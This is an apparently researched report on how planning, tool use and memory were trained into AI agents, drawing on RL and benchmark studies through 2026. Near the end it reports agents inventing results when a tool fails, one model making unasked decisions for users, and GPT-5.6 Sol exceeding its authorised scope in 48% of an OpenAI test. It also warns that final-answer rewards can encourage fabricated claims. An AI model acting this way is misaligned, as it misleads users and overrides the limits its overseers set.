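Sang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way for models to discover strategies that are absent from human data. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even with many attempts.

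In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models matched them and usually did better. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study, also links common training methods of this type to a loss of variety in a model's output.

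One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if a smaller model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some answers by hand and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved. Lucky guesses may therefore explain part of the pattern on difficult mathematics, but probably not all of it.

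Later experiments gave mixed results on whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model had failed before training and solved afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on problems that chained several calculations together. Models learned to solve chains of three to five parts if they had already seen two-part examples, but did not improve if they had seen only the separate calculations. This conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that practising parts a model can already solve can produce solutions that the base model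 could not.

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the new ideas that ordinary training lacks. In each of three rounds, they gave a model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, but here the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher.

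Training can improve a model's reasoning by changing only a small share of its tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's top choice whenever the two differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2% on its own. So the base model could do most of the reasoning once a few important choices were made for it. It could not reliably make those choices itself, and a method that favoured its own most probable responses brought no gain on these problems.

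All these experiments use problems that a model answers in one go. Yue and colleagues suggested that training might add more when a model interacts with an environment over several turns, as an agent does. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who the director is. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original agent solved 77 and the trained one 81. On mathematics problems without tools, both solved 84.

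The gain of four questions is weak evidence. After training, the agent solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. An agent trained to copy expert searches on the same practice questions solved 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved just one that the other agent missed.

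In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference. On four benchmarks, including programming and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. The researchers also put trained and untrained agents in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases. It completed 38.5% of the programming tasks after these mistakes, compared with 22.9% for the untrained agent. When the agents had only a few turns, the trained agent's lead shrank or disappeared, presumably because there was less time to recover.

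The need to recover from errors also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is unable to do a job or just unreliable at it. Suppose a long job goes wrong at ten points, and the agent must recover each time. If it recovers half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. If it recovers 80% of the time, about one in nine will. In a test with 64 attempts, the first agent would usually fail every time and be recorded as unable to do the job, although it can sometimes make every decision correctly. Reliability also matters in practice, because a purchasing agent cannot place 1,000 orders and keep only the best one.

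Most of these studies used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and much less training than the leading companies can afford, so they cannot establish how much new ability the largest training runs add. Planning can move into the model either way, because a model that reliably makes choices it used to make only occasionally no longer needs a program to search through its attempts. The dispute matters more for the forecast's third stage, since agents that mainly get better at using what they already know would have less room to improve without new data or stronger teachers.

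### Dating the change

A reasonable date range for planning as a capability is September 2024 to early 2026. It begins with o1 and ends with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which overtook leading symbolic planners on tasks with complete rules. The forecast's boundary of 2025 falls inside this range. In early 2026, planning was still unreliable for travel, shopping and other work in which an agent has to discover the constraints as it goes, which fits the forecast's description of 2025 to 2027 as a period of transition.

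## How tool use was trained into the model

To carry out a plan to compare three suppliers, an agent has to open their web pages. Sang and colleagues divide tool use into planning, or deciding when to call which tool, and execution, or writing a call that the software can run. Developers first asked models only for execution and kept the planning in code.

### From single calls to trained calls

In a single function call, the model turns the user's question into one tool call, such as a request for the price of a box. Code then runs the call and decides what happens next. Larger systems ran several such steps in a fixed order. HuggingGPT, for example, used ChatGPT to plan the subtasks, then choose a specialist model for each, then write up the results.

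ReAct, from October 2022, gave the model more control through worked examples in its prompt, which showed a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. The model wrote the thoughts and actions, and the code supplied the observations, as in the plain loop that found the box suppliers. But the model had not been trained to use tools this way, so the method depended on how well it could follow the examples.

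Toolformer, which Meta released in February 2023, learned some of these decisions in training. A model inserted possible calls to tools such as a calculator or a search engine into ordinary text. Software ran the calls, and the researchers kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on text that included these calls. Nobody had to label good calls by hand. However, the model did not learn to use one tool's output as the input to another or to search again after a poor result.

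OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in April 2025, on both how and when to use tools (OpenAI, 2025). When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the model can search for utility data, write Python code for a forecast and draw a graph. If a search turns up little, it can try another. It calls tools while reasoning, so it can change its plan based on the results.

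### Which tokens the training changes

OpenAI did not publish its training method, but *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar one in full for a single tool, a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Such training needs an environment, which supplies tasks, tools that respond to calls and a way to check the result. In Search-R1, each task was a factual question with a known answer. The prompt told the model to reason, to search any number of times and to label each part of its output. Whenever the model finished a query, the software paused generation, ran the search and inserted the top three passages into the text. If the model produced neither a query nor an answer, the software inserted a sentence telling it to rethink. The attempt ended when the model gave an answer or reached a maximum number of actions. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the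 known one and 0 otherwise.

The table shows a trained model's attempt to answer the question "In what city and state was the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious born?" The last column marks the text that training would adjust.

| Segment | Who produced it | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and question | Researchers | No |
| Reasoning: it needs the singer's birthplace | Model | Yes |
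| Query: "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| Passage: the fragrance is by Britney Spears | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning: it needs Spears's birthplace | Model | Yes |
| Query: "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| Passage: Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning and query: where McComb is | Model | Yes |
| Passage: McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
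| Reasoning and answer: McComb, Mississippi | Model | Yes |

A model that had the same kind of training without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The model reads the passages, but training does not teach it to write them. In simplified form, the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to increase

J = Σ I_t · A_t · log π_θ(y_t | y_<t) / Σ I_t

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the text before it, and A_t is the advantage, which is positive when the attempt went better than expected. The mask I_t is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine. Suppose 220 of an attempt's 300 tokens come from retrieved passages. Without the mask, almost three-quarters of the terms in the sum would make the model more or less likely to produce encyclopedia text that came from the search engine.

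A model with 7 billion parameters answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question sets after training with the mask, and 34.3% after training without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, still gives the same rule and warns that a masking bug can ruin a training run without any visible error.

Jin and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the decisions between code and model:

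| Method, with a 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No search, no extra training | 18.1% |
| Untrained model prompted to decide when to search (Search-o1) | 20.6% |
| Prompted alternation of reasoning and search (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One fixed search before answering | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 43.1% |

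Before training, the fixed search beat both of the more flexible methods, so a developer in early 2025 who scripted the search for a small model was making a sensible choice. After training, the model did better by choosing its own searches. Part of that gain came from practice on similar questions, which the fixed method didn't have, but the model that practised without a search engine reached only 27.6%. The size of the gain also depended on the training algorithm. The model scored 43.1% with PPO, an older method that uses a second neural network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and 35.0% with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

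Even with factual questions, the reward was crude. One question asked for the title of Weezer's first album. The model answered "Weezer", which is the actual title, but the attempt counted as a failure because the expected answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album".

### Invented tools and tasks

Search-R1 learned to use one tool, but a general agent has to use tools it has never seen. Developers have therefore built large collections of imitation tools, since few companies would let a partly trained model practise on their order systems.

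*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how the company produced examples of tool use for training. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each one tasks with written criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, and a separate simulator ran the tools, tracked the effects of each call and sometimes returned a partial failure. Another model judged the attempts, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

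K2 learned to use tools first by imitating these filtered records, then by trial and error through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning was partly on software tasks where real tests could check the result, and the training system could run more than 10,000 isolated computers at once.

By 2026, developers were also generating the environments automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes a program that starts from the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working set of tools. The program maps which tools produce the information that others need and creates tasks by tracing paths through this map, so no task can require a tool that does not exist. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a badly formatted tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1, which saves the computing time that a long failed attempt would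 use.

Training on invented tools improves scores on other tests, though the published gains for smaller models are modest. In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with distracting tools, vague requests and faulty outputs raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 56.5 to 59.9 on one test of function calling and from 53.0 to 59.3 on another. When the model learned from examples before this training, the scores reached 62.1 and 61.8.

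Researchers disagree about how much of tool use to train at once. Some train only a planner, which chooses the tools, and leave the writing of calls to a separate model with fixed parameters. They argue that a single reward at the end gives too little information about whether an attempt failed because of a bad decision or a badly written call. Training one model on everything, as Search-R1 did, makes the reward harder to interpret but lets the model learn from the exact errors its own calls produce. Moonshot has extended reinforcement learning to much longer jobs. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes attempts up to a million tokens long, for which the training system preserves the state of both the attempt and the computer the model is using.

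### Why a standard connection spread

Many of the real tools that Moonshot collected use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server lists an application's tools, describes what each does and what inputs it needs, and runs the calls it receives. Connecting ten agents to 50 applications could take 500 separate pieces of code without a standard, but only 60 with MCP, because each agent and each application needs to support it only once.

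Such a standard is more useful when the model can decide how to use a tool. In a pipeline, a programmer still has to decide where each call belongs, even if the tool has a clear description. A trained model can read the description during a task, so a user can add a tool that the agent's developer has never heard of. This fits Sang and colleagues' view that the harness starts supporting an ability once the model has acquired it. However, MCP came out five months before o3, so o3's training can help explain why MCP spread but not why it was invented.

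The standard also helped to train the models, because thousands of tools with descriptions in one format are convenient training material. *TOUCAN* (2025) used real MCP tools to produce 1.5 million examples of tool use. Live servers are less suitable for practice. The developers of K2-Horizon found that these servers were unstable and accepted a limited number of calls, so they used a language model to imitate the servers' responses.

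By July 2026, leading models scored close together on one test of tool use but further apart on another. Moonshot's announcement of K3 (Kimi, 2026) compares six models from four companies on MCP Atlas, a test of work with MCP tools, and all six scored between 82.6% and 84.7%. On Toolathlon-Verified, another test of tool use, they ranged from 59.9% to 77.9%, so the close scores on MCP Atlas may be due as much to that test as to the models.

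MCP also competes with agents that use an application's ordinary screen. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as a model that can work across websites and desktop programs without a dedicated connection to each one.

### Research agents

Early AI search services such as Perplexity expanded the user's query, retrieved pages and wrote an answer, in that order. Google's first Deep Research agent still relied on a pipeline. OpenAI's agent, released in February 2025, used a version of o3 trained for research, so the model could decide which lead to follow and when it had enough material to start writing. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab later released open models of this type.

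Scores on BrowseComp, which asks for short facts that are hard to find on the web, have risen quickly. According to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 acheivement on HLE* (2025), Moonshot's best model scored 60.2% in November 2025 and could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Eight months later, Moonshot's K3 scored 91.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. A table by R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for several agents working together.

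The tasks have also grown. To write a report on 42 years of the market for specialised AI chips, K3 made more than 2,800 web searches and page requests and revised its work over 120 times. BrowseComp tests for short, checkable answers, so it does not measure the quality of such a report. Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the final answer may make fabrication worse, because a model can reach the right answer through a claim that its sources do not support.

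### Agents that operate a screen

Early screen-operating agents combined separate parts. AppAgent, which worked on phones, read the structured list of buttons and text fields that an app provides, and a general-purpose model chose where to tap. Mobile-Agent worked from screenshots instead. One program detected objects, another read the text, and the code passed the results to the model, which could not press a button that the detector had missed.

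UI-TARS, from January 2025, combined these steps in one model, which took the screen as input and produced the next click or keystroke. It learned mainly from recorded examples. Later models such as GUI-Owl added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes. This is harder with a screen than with a search engine, because a pop-up or a new layout can change a task between attempts, and a click a few pixels off can make the later steps fail.

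The standard test, OSWorld-Verified, gives an agent tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) explains that the agent works through the screen with mouse and keyboard, and that a program written for each task checks the result. Some developers also let the agent edit files directly. R&D World's June 2026 table lists scores of 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

A newer version, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at roughly 75 minutes. According to the software company Vellum, the test has two scoring methods, so figures from different companies may not be comparable. Either way, 40 minutes is a long time to wait for work that fails fairly often, so a direct connection is likely to remain the better choice for an application that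 has one.

### When the tool changes or the task is impossible

In training, the tools usually work and the task usually has a solution. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when neither is true in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct tool use and another by reinforcement learning, using tasks about maps and calculations. Both copies did almost perfectly under their training conditions, before the researchers changed the tools.

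The model trained by reinforcement learning adapted better to small changes than the one trained by imitation. It made fewer errors when random strings replaced the tools' names, and it switched tools when a tool returned a message to use a different one. The model trained by imitation often treated that message as a success and continued with made-up results. But both models did much worse when the documentation they were given reversed the order in which two tools had to run, and they often kept to the order from training.

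When an essential tool failed and no other could replace it, the model trained by imitation ignored the error and made up an answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually noticed the error but still made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was designed as if every task had a solution and gave no credit for admitting failure.

Training had made the problem worse. The original model declined 12.2% of these impossible tasks, while the imitator declined 0.2%. When the researchers included deliberate disruptions in 30% of the imitators' training examples, the refusal rate rose to 99.6%. When the only disruptions were fatal errors, refusals rose almost as much, but the model still did badly when a familiar tool's new description forbade its use or when the order of the tools was reversed. A model can learn to stop, but it may need separate practice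 for each kind of disruption. The researchers did not try this remedy with reinforcement learning.

One small model cannot show how often the best models of late 2026 make these mistakes, but their developers report related ones. Kimi warns that K3's training on long, difficult tasks can lead it to make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is unclear. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but one company's test covers only some of the ways a tool can fail.

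Developers trained tool use into leading models mainly between January 2025 and July 2026. The period began with UI-TARS and o3, and by its end several companies had models that completed more than 80% of the tasks on tests with unfamiliar tools or an ordinary desktop. The forecast correctly predicted the year this transition began. It has taken longer to train models to recognize when they should stop using tools and tell the user that something is wrong. A purchasing agent would need this skill the first time a supplier's order system went down.

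## How far memory has moved into the model

A purchasing agent needs three kinds of memory. Long context is the problem of using all the text in front of it, such as when it compares prices in a 300-page catalogue. Context management means choosing what stays once the catalogue, the web pages and the agent's own notes outgrow the context window. Persistent memory carries information from one session to the next, so the agent can still recall next month that the third supplier gives prices only on request.

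| Kind of memory | Version in the harness | Version in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Code splits a long text and passes on only some of it | Training on long texts enables the model to read the whole |
| Context management | Code drops old text or orders a summary at a set length | The model learns what to delete and what to write in its place |
| Persistent memory | Software loads notes or database entries into the next session | The parameters, or vectors inside the network, hold the knowledge |

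Sang and colleagues find that the move into the model is clearest for the two kinds of short-term memory, and they describe most long-term stores as "not yet fully model-native".

### Reading more at once

GPT-3's context window held about 2,000 tokens in 2020, so harness code had to decide which parts of a long text the model saw. The simplest method, a sliding window, keeps the most recent text and drops everything earlier, even if the model needs it. Vector search instead stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current question. Giving the fetched passages to a model is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works well for finding single facts in huge collections, but too many passages distract the model from the useful ones.

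Longer context windows required engineering as well as training. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, normally compares every pair, so a text five times as long needs 25 times as many comparisons. FlashAttention, a program from 2022, made the same calculation faster by moving less data. Models also need a way to represent positions further apart than any in their training texts. RoPE, a common scheme, represents the distance between two tokens as a rotation and extends fairly well to longer texts.

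None of this teaches a model to use the extra context. Developers therefore train it on long texts that contain one relevant fact, or on questions whose answers depend on several documents, and gradually increase the length and the number of distractions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M (January 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (March 2025), which both have million-token windows, received this kind of training.

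Models find facts in a long text more easily than they reason over it. UltraLLaDA, a research model from October 2025, was stable up to 128,000 tokens for retrieval but only up to 32,000 for multi-step reasoning. Models also tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed such failures partly to companies training a model on shorter texts than users later give it. He called longer contexts an engineering problem, mainly of storing the intermediate results that the model needs for every token in the context window. Patel was less confident because context windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but then stayed in roughly the same range for two years.

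### Learning what to delete

A model with a large context window still does better if the window isn't full of irrelevant text. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to remove such text from its own context. Sang co-wrote both this paper and the survey, which presents the paper's method, MemAct, as the highest level of internalisation.

MemAct gives every turn in the history an identifying number. Besides searching, the model can call a tool named Prune&Write, listing the turns to remove and writing a note to replace them. The harness then deletes those turns. The note stays in the history with its own number, so the model can delete it later too.

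Deletion complicates training because a model's internal state at each token depends on all the text before it. A record of the attempt without the deleted turns would not match what the model had read when it acted, so the training software splits each attempt at every deletion and restores the context the model had in each segment. As in GRPO, each attempt gets a single advantage, which applies to all its segments. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, and exceeding 20,000 tokens or 40 steps brings a penalty of 0.1.

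Even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the tool badly when the researchers first tried them. They ignored it, called it repeatedly or lost track of the task afterwards. To produce training examples, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with reminders to tidy up its context, gentle ones from 8,000 tokens and strict ones from 16,000. They kept the successful attempts, removed the reminders and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

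The main test combined several unrelated questions into one task. Training tasks had at most three questions and test tasks had up to eight, with 200 test tasks for each number of questions tested.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with eight questions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code keeps the last 8,000 tokens | 49.5% | 47.5% | 38,000 |
| The same, plus a summary of dropped text | 50.1% | 47.1% | 41,000 |
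| Search-R1 (same training data, no deletion) | 51.4% | 39.3% | 193,000 |
| Qwen3-235B with its full history | 53.1% | 48.9% | 167,000 |
| MemAct, imitation only | 55.3% | 49.3% | 94,000 |
| MemAct, with a memory action every five turns | 58.2% | 51.6% | 70,000 |
| MemAct | 59.1% | 54.3% | 82,000 |

The comparison with Search-R1 is the most informative, because Search-R1 differs from MemAct mainly in lacking the memory tool. With eight questions, the tool added 15 percentage points. On single questions it added almost nothing (53.7% against 53.5%), presumably because the history stayed short.

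Letting the model choose when to delete mattered much less than letting it choose what to delete. When code forced a memory action every five turns, average accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The 2.7-point gap with eight questions could be chance in a test of this size. So the main benefit of moving memory into the model seems to come from letting it judge what is worth keeping, and a simple timer can decide when it does so.

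The main danger is that the model cannot recover a detail once it has deleted it. It is also hard to tell which deletion ruined an attempt, because the reward comes only at the end.

### Compaction that the model is trained for

A commercial version followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) describes the model as the company's first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. It also reports that OpenAI saw the model work on one task for more than 24 hours.

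The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 58.1%, compared with 52.8%. These gains do not isolate the effect of trained compaction, because the new model also reasoned for longer and had other new training. Control is still divided between Codex, which starts compaction at a set length, and the model, which selects what to keep. MemAct has a similar division, with a five-turn timer.

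A calculation shows why the quality of each summary matters so much. As an illustration, suppose a session runs to 3 million tokens in a window of 200,000, and each summary takes up 20,000. The first window holds 200,000 tokens of work and each later one has room for 180,000, so the agent needs (3,000,000 − 200,000)/180,000, or about 16, compactions. If each one keeps a certain fact from the start of the session with probability 0.98, the fact reaches the end with probability

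0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72

If the job depends on ten such facts and the losses are independent, all ten survive only about 4% of the time. For one fact to have a 95% chance of surviving the session, each compaction would have to keep it 99.7% of the time. A million-token window would raise that fact's chance to 94% without better summaries, because the session would need only three compactions.

A fact that seemed important enough to include in one summary will probably be included in the next, so real losses are not independent. An agent can also save a fact to a file before compaction and read it again later, if the summary still mentions the file.

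Prompts still shape compaction in 2026 models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* advises developers on behaviours including compaction summaries, writing style and the use of subagents.

### Remembering across sessions

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes persistent learning with an equation that covers both the harness and the model:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

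Here θₙ stands for the model's parameters at stage n, sₙ for everything the harness retains (notes, saved procedures, databases) and eₙ for new experience, such as a failed order and the supplier's explanation. The update rule Uₙ turns these into new parameters and a new harness state. If the parameters stay fixed, as they usually do in commercial agents, everything the agent learns has to be stored in the harness state.

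For the purchasing agent, this could be a line in a text file stating that the third supplier needs a request for a quote. The next month, the harness loads the file and the model reads it. *Continual Learning Exam* sorts agents by how the contents of such memory are decided. On its lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and how it stores the lesson, while on the next tier the agent makes these choices as it works. The paper places Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with early signs of the next.

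Control over memory can move into the model while the memories stay in files. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes work in this direction, in which Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows the next task, and a process called "dreaming" later organises the memories and corrects mistakes in them.

MemoryLLM, a research model, moves the storage into the model as well. It holds a set of latent memory tokens, which are vectors inside the network instead of readable words, and updates them as it processes new text. Other methods continue training on new material, edit a few parameters to change a single fact, or attach small trainable modules to a frozen model. Knowledge stored in these ways needs no search and takes up no room in the context window, but it is harder to inspect and correct than a line in a file, and new facts can interfere with old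 ones.

This interference, known as catastrophic forgetting, has been a problem for neural networks since the 1980s. It holds back Sutton's OaK design, as does loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. The May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that interference may not be fundamental and that common techniques, such as pulling the parameters gently towards zero during training, greatly reduce the loss of plasticity.

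Google recently proposed giving models a sleep phase. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. During sleep, the model switches on extra parameters and trains its slower parts to reproduce what the faster ones have learned. A second stage, which Google calls dreaming, is meant for self-improvement. The researchers report good results on absorbing facts, learning from a few examples, reading long texts and learning tasks in sequence. But Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which introduced the work to a wider audience in October 2026, describes models in use as still "largely static".

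### How much agents learn from experience

A high score on a series of tasks can come from a strong model that learns nothing along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated the two by running each agent twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

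If an agent scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with its history, it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, and experts checked that each contains something to learn. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

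| How the agent remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
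| Codex, with automatic compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model keeps | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 matched the full history when both used the same model, and the margins of error are wide. The benchmark may also favour the full history because its sequences are only tens of problems long. Still, neither model learned more when it wrote its own notes, which suggests that models in mid-2026 were not yet good at choosing what to write down. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback had disproved them.

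*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, used newer models and longer chains of work. Each of its 120 tasks is a ladder of five assignments from one professional role, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one ladder, a chip engineer reviews fixes to a processor design, tests them, adapts them to an older version and finally writes a notice for customers. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the harness kept its memories throughout. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completing 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the assignments. Both pass rates include assignments passed after one revision based on feedback.

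These scores are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because an agent that fails one assignment also misses every later one in the ladder. An agent that never improved, with a 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached, would pass about 47% of all the assignments and finish about 25% of the ladders. Opus 5 may have learned a lot, or it may just be a strong model that sometimes misses one of the roughly 27 criteria in each assignment. Distinguishing these explanations would require a run in which the agent starts fresh.

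Neither benchmark tested methods that update the parameters, so the most ambitious form of memory has no place in either ranking.

### Missing piece or minor gap?

Patel is the best-known advocate of the view that AI's main shortcoming is its lack of persistent learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Patel's example is his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he cannot coach it to improve as he would an employee. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that if an AI that learned like a person were close, companies would have little reason to train models to use web browsers and Excel.

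Amodei replied in the February interview that agents can get most of the way without it. He said a million tokens is as much as a person reads in days or weeks, and a coding agent can read a whole codebase in one session, while a new employee might need six months to understand it. Patel objected that a codebase is itself a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his point, since it means a model can learn what it needs from context whenever the knowledge is written down.

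A firm can record which suppliers deliver late, but an experienced buyer's unwritten sense of who will bend the rules in a shortage is harder to put in a file. *Prosaic Continual Learning* still expects notes and long contexts to become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using them. It also mentions that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple because the note was at the start of its context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* counters that whatever a model learns in context still disappears when the conversation ends, and argues that models may start learning in their parameters sooner than most people assume.

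The benchmarks support Patel's view of the size of the problem, since the best agent in Asawa and colleagues' test achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. But they do not show that the solution has to be in the model's parameters, because agents might close much of the gap by choosing better what to write down.

Several people have put dates on a solution:

| Who and when | Prediction | Due |
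|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, February 2026 | Skills and context will mostly solve it, and this will be clear within the year | End of 2026 or February 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario, April 2025 | The leading model's parameters change daily | Early 2027 |
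| *Prosaic Continual Learning* | Notes and long contexts become quite useful | End of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" that a single model learns on the job | February 2027 to February 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, June 2025 | 50% chance that AI learns office jobs as easily as a person does | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | The same ability, as a median estimate | 2032 |
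| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents' failings, including this one | About 2035 |

None of these deadlines had passed by 5 December 2026. Douglas's is less than a month away and looks likely to be missed, given the October results and Google's description of current models. Mowshowitz's prediction is easier to meet. Agents now routinely use notes and saved skills, so whether he is right depends on whether a gain of a quarter counts as good enough. Amodei had said earlier, in the summer of 2025, that the problem was easier than it seemed, but he gave no date by which that could be proved wrong.

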